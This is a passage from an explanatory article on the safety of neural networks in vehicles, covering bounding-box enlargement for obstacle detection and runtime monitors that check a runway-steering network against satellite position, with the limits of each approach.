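Adjusting the network's output to make it safer has similar limits. Fenn and colleagues discuss a method from the car industry that enlarges the rectangle a network draws around an obstacle. A mathematical proof gives the smallest enlargement that ensures the rectangle contains the whole obstacle, for the range of accuracy measured during training. The method doesn't help if the network misses the obstacle, because there is no rectangle to enlarge.

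The most promising check for runway steering is a separate measurement of the aircraft's position, perhaps from satellite navigation. It could be less precise than the network's estimate, because the monitor only has to keep the aircraft within its bounds. But any uncertainty in the measurement reduces the room for recovery. In the earlier example, a position that might be wrong by 3 metres would reduce the threshold from 4 metres to 1, and the monitor would again interrupt normal steering.

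A more precise signal would solve that problem, but it might also be good enough to steer the aircraft without a camera. Conventional automatic landing systems already do this at some airports by following a radio beam that marks the centreline. A runway network would be most useful at airports without such a beam, where its monitor would also have less to check the network against.
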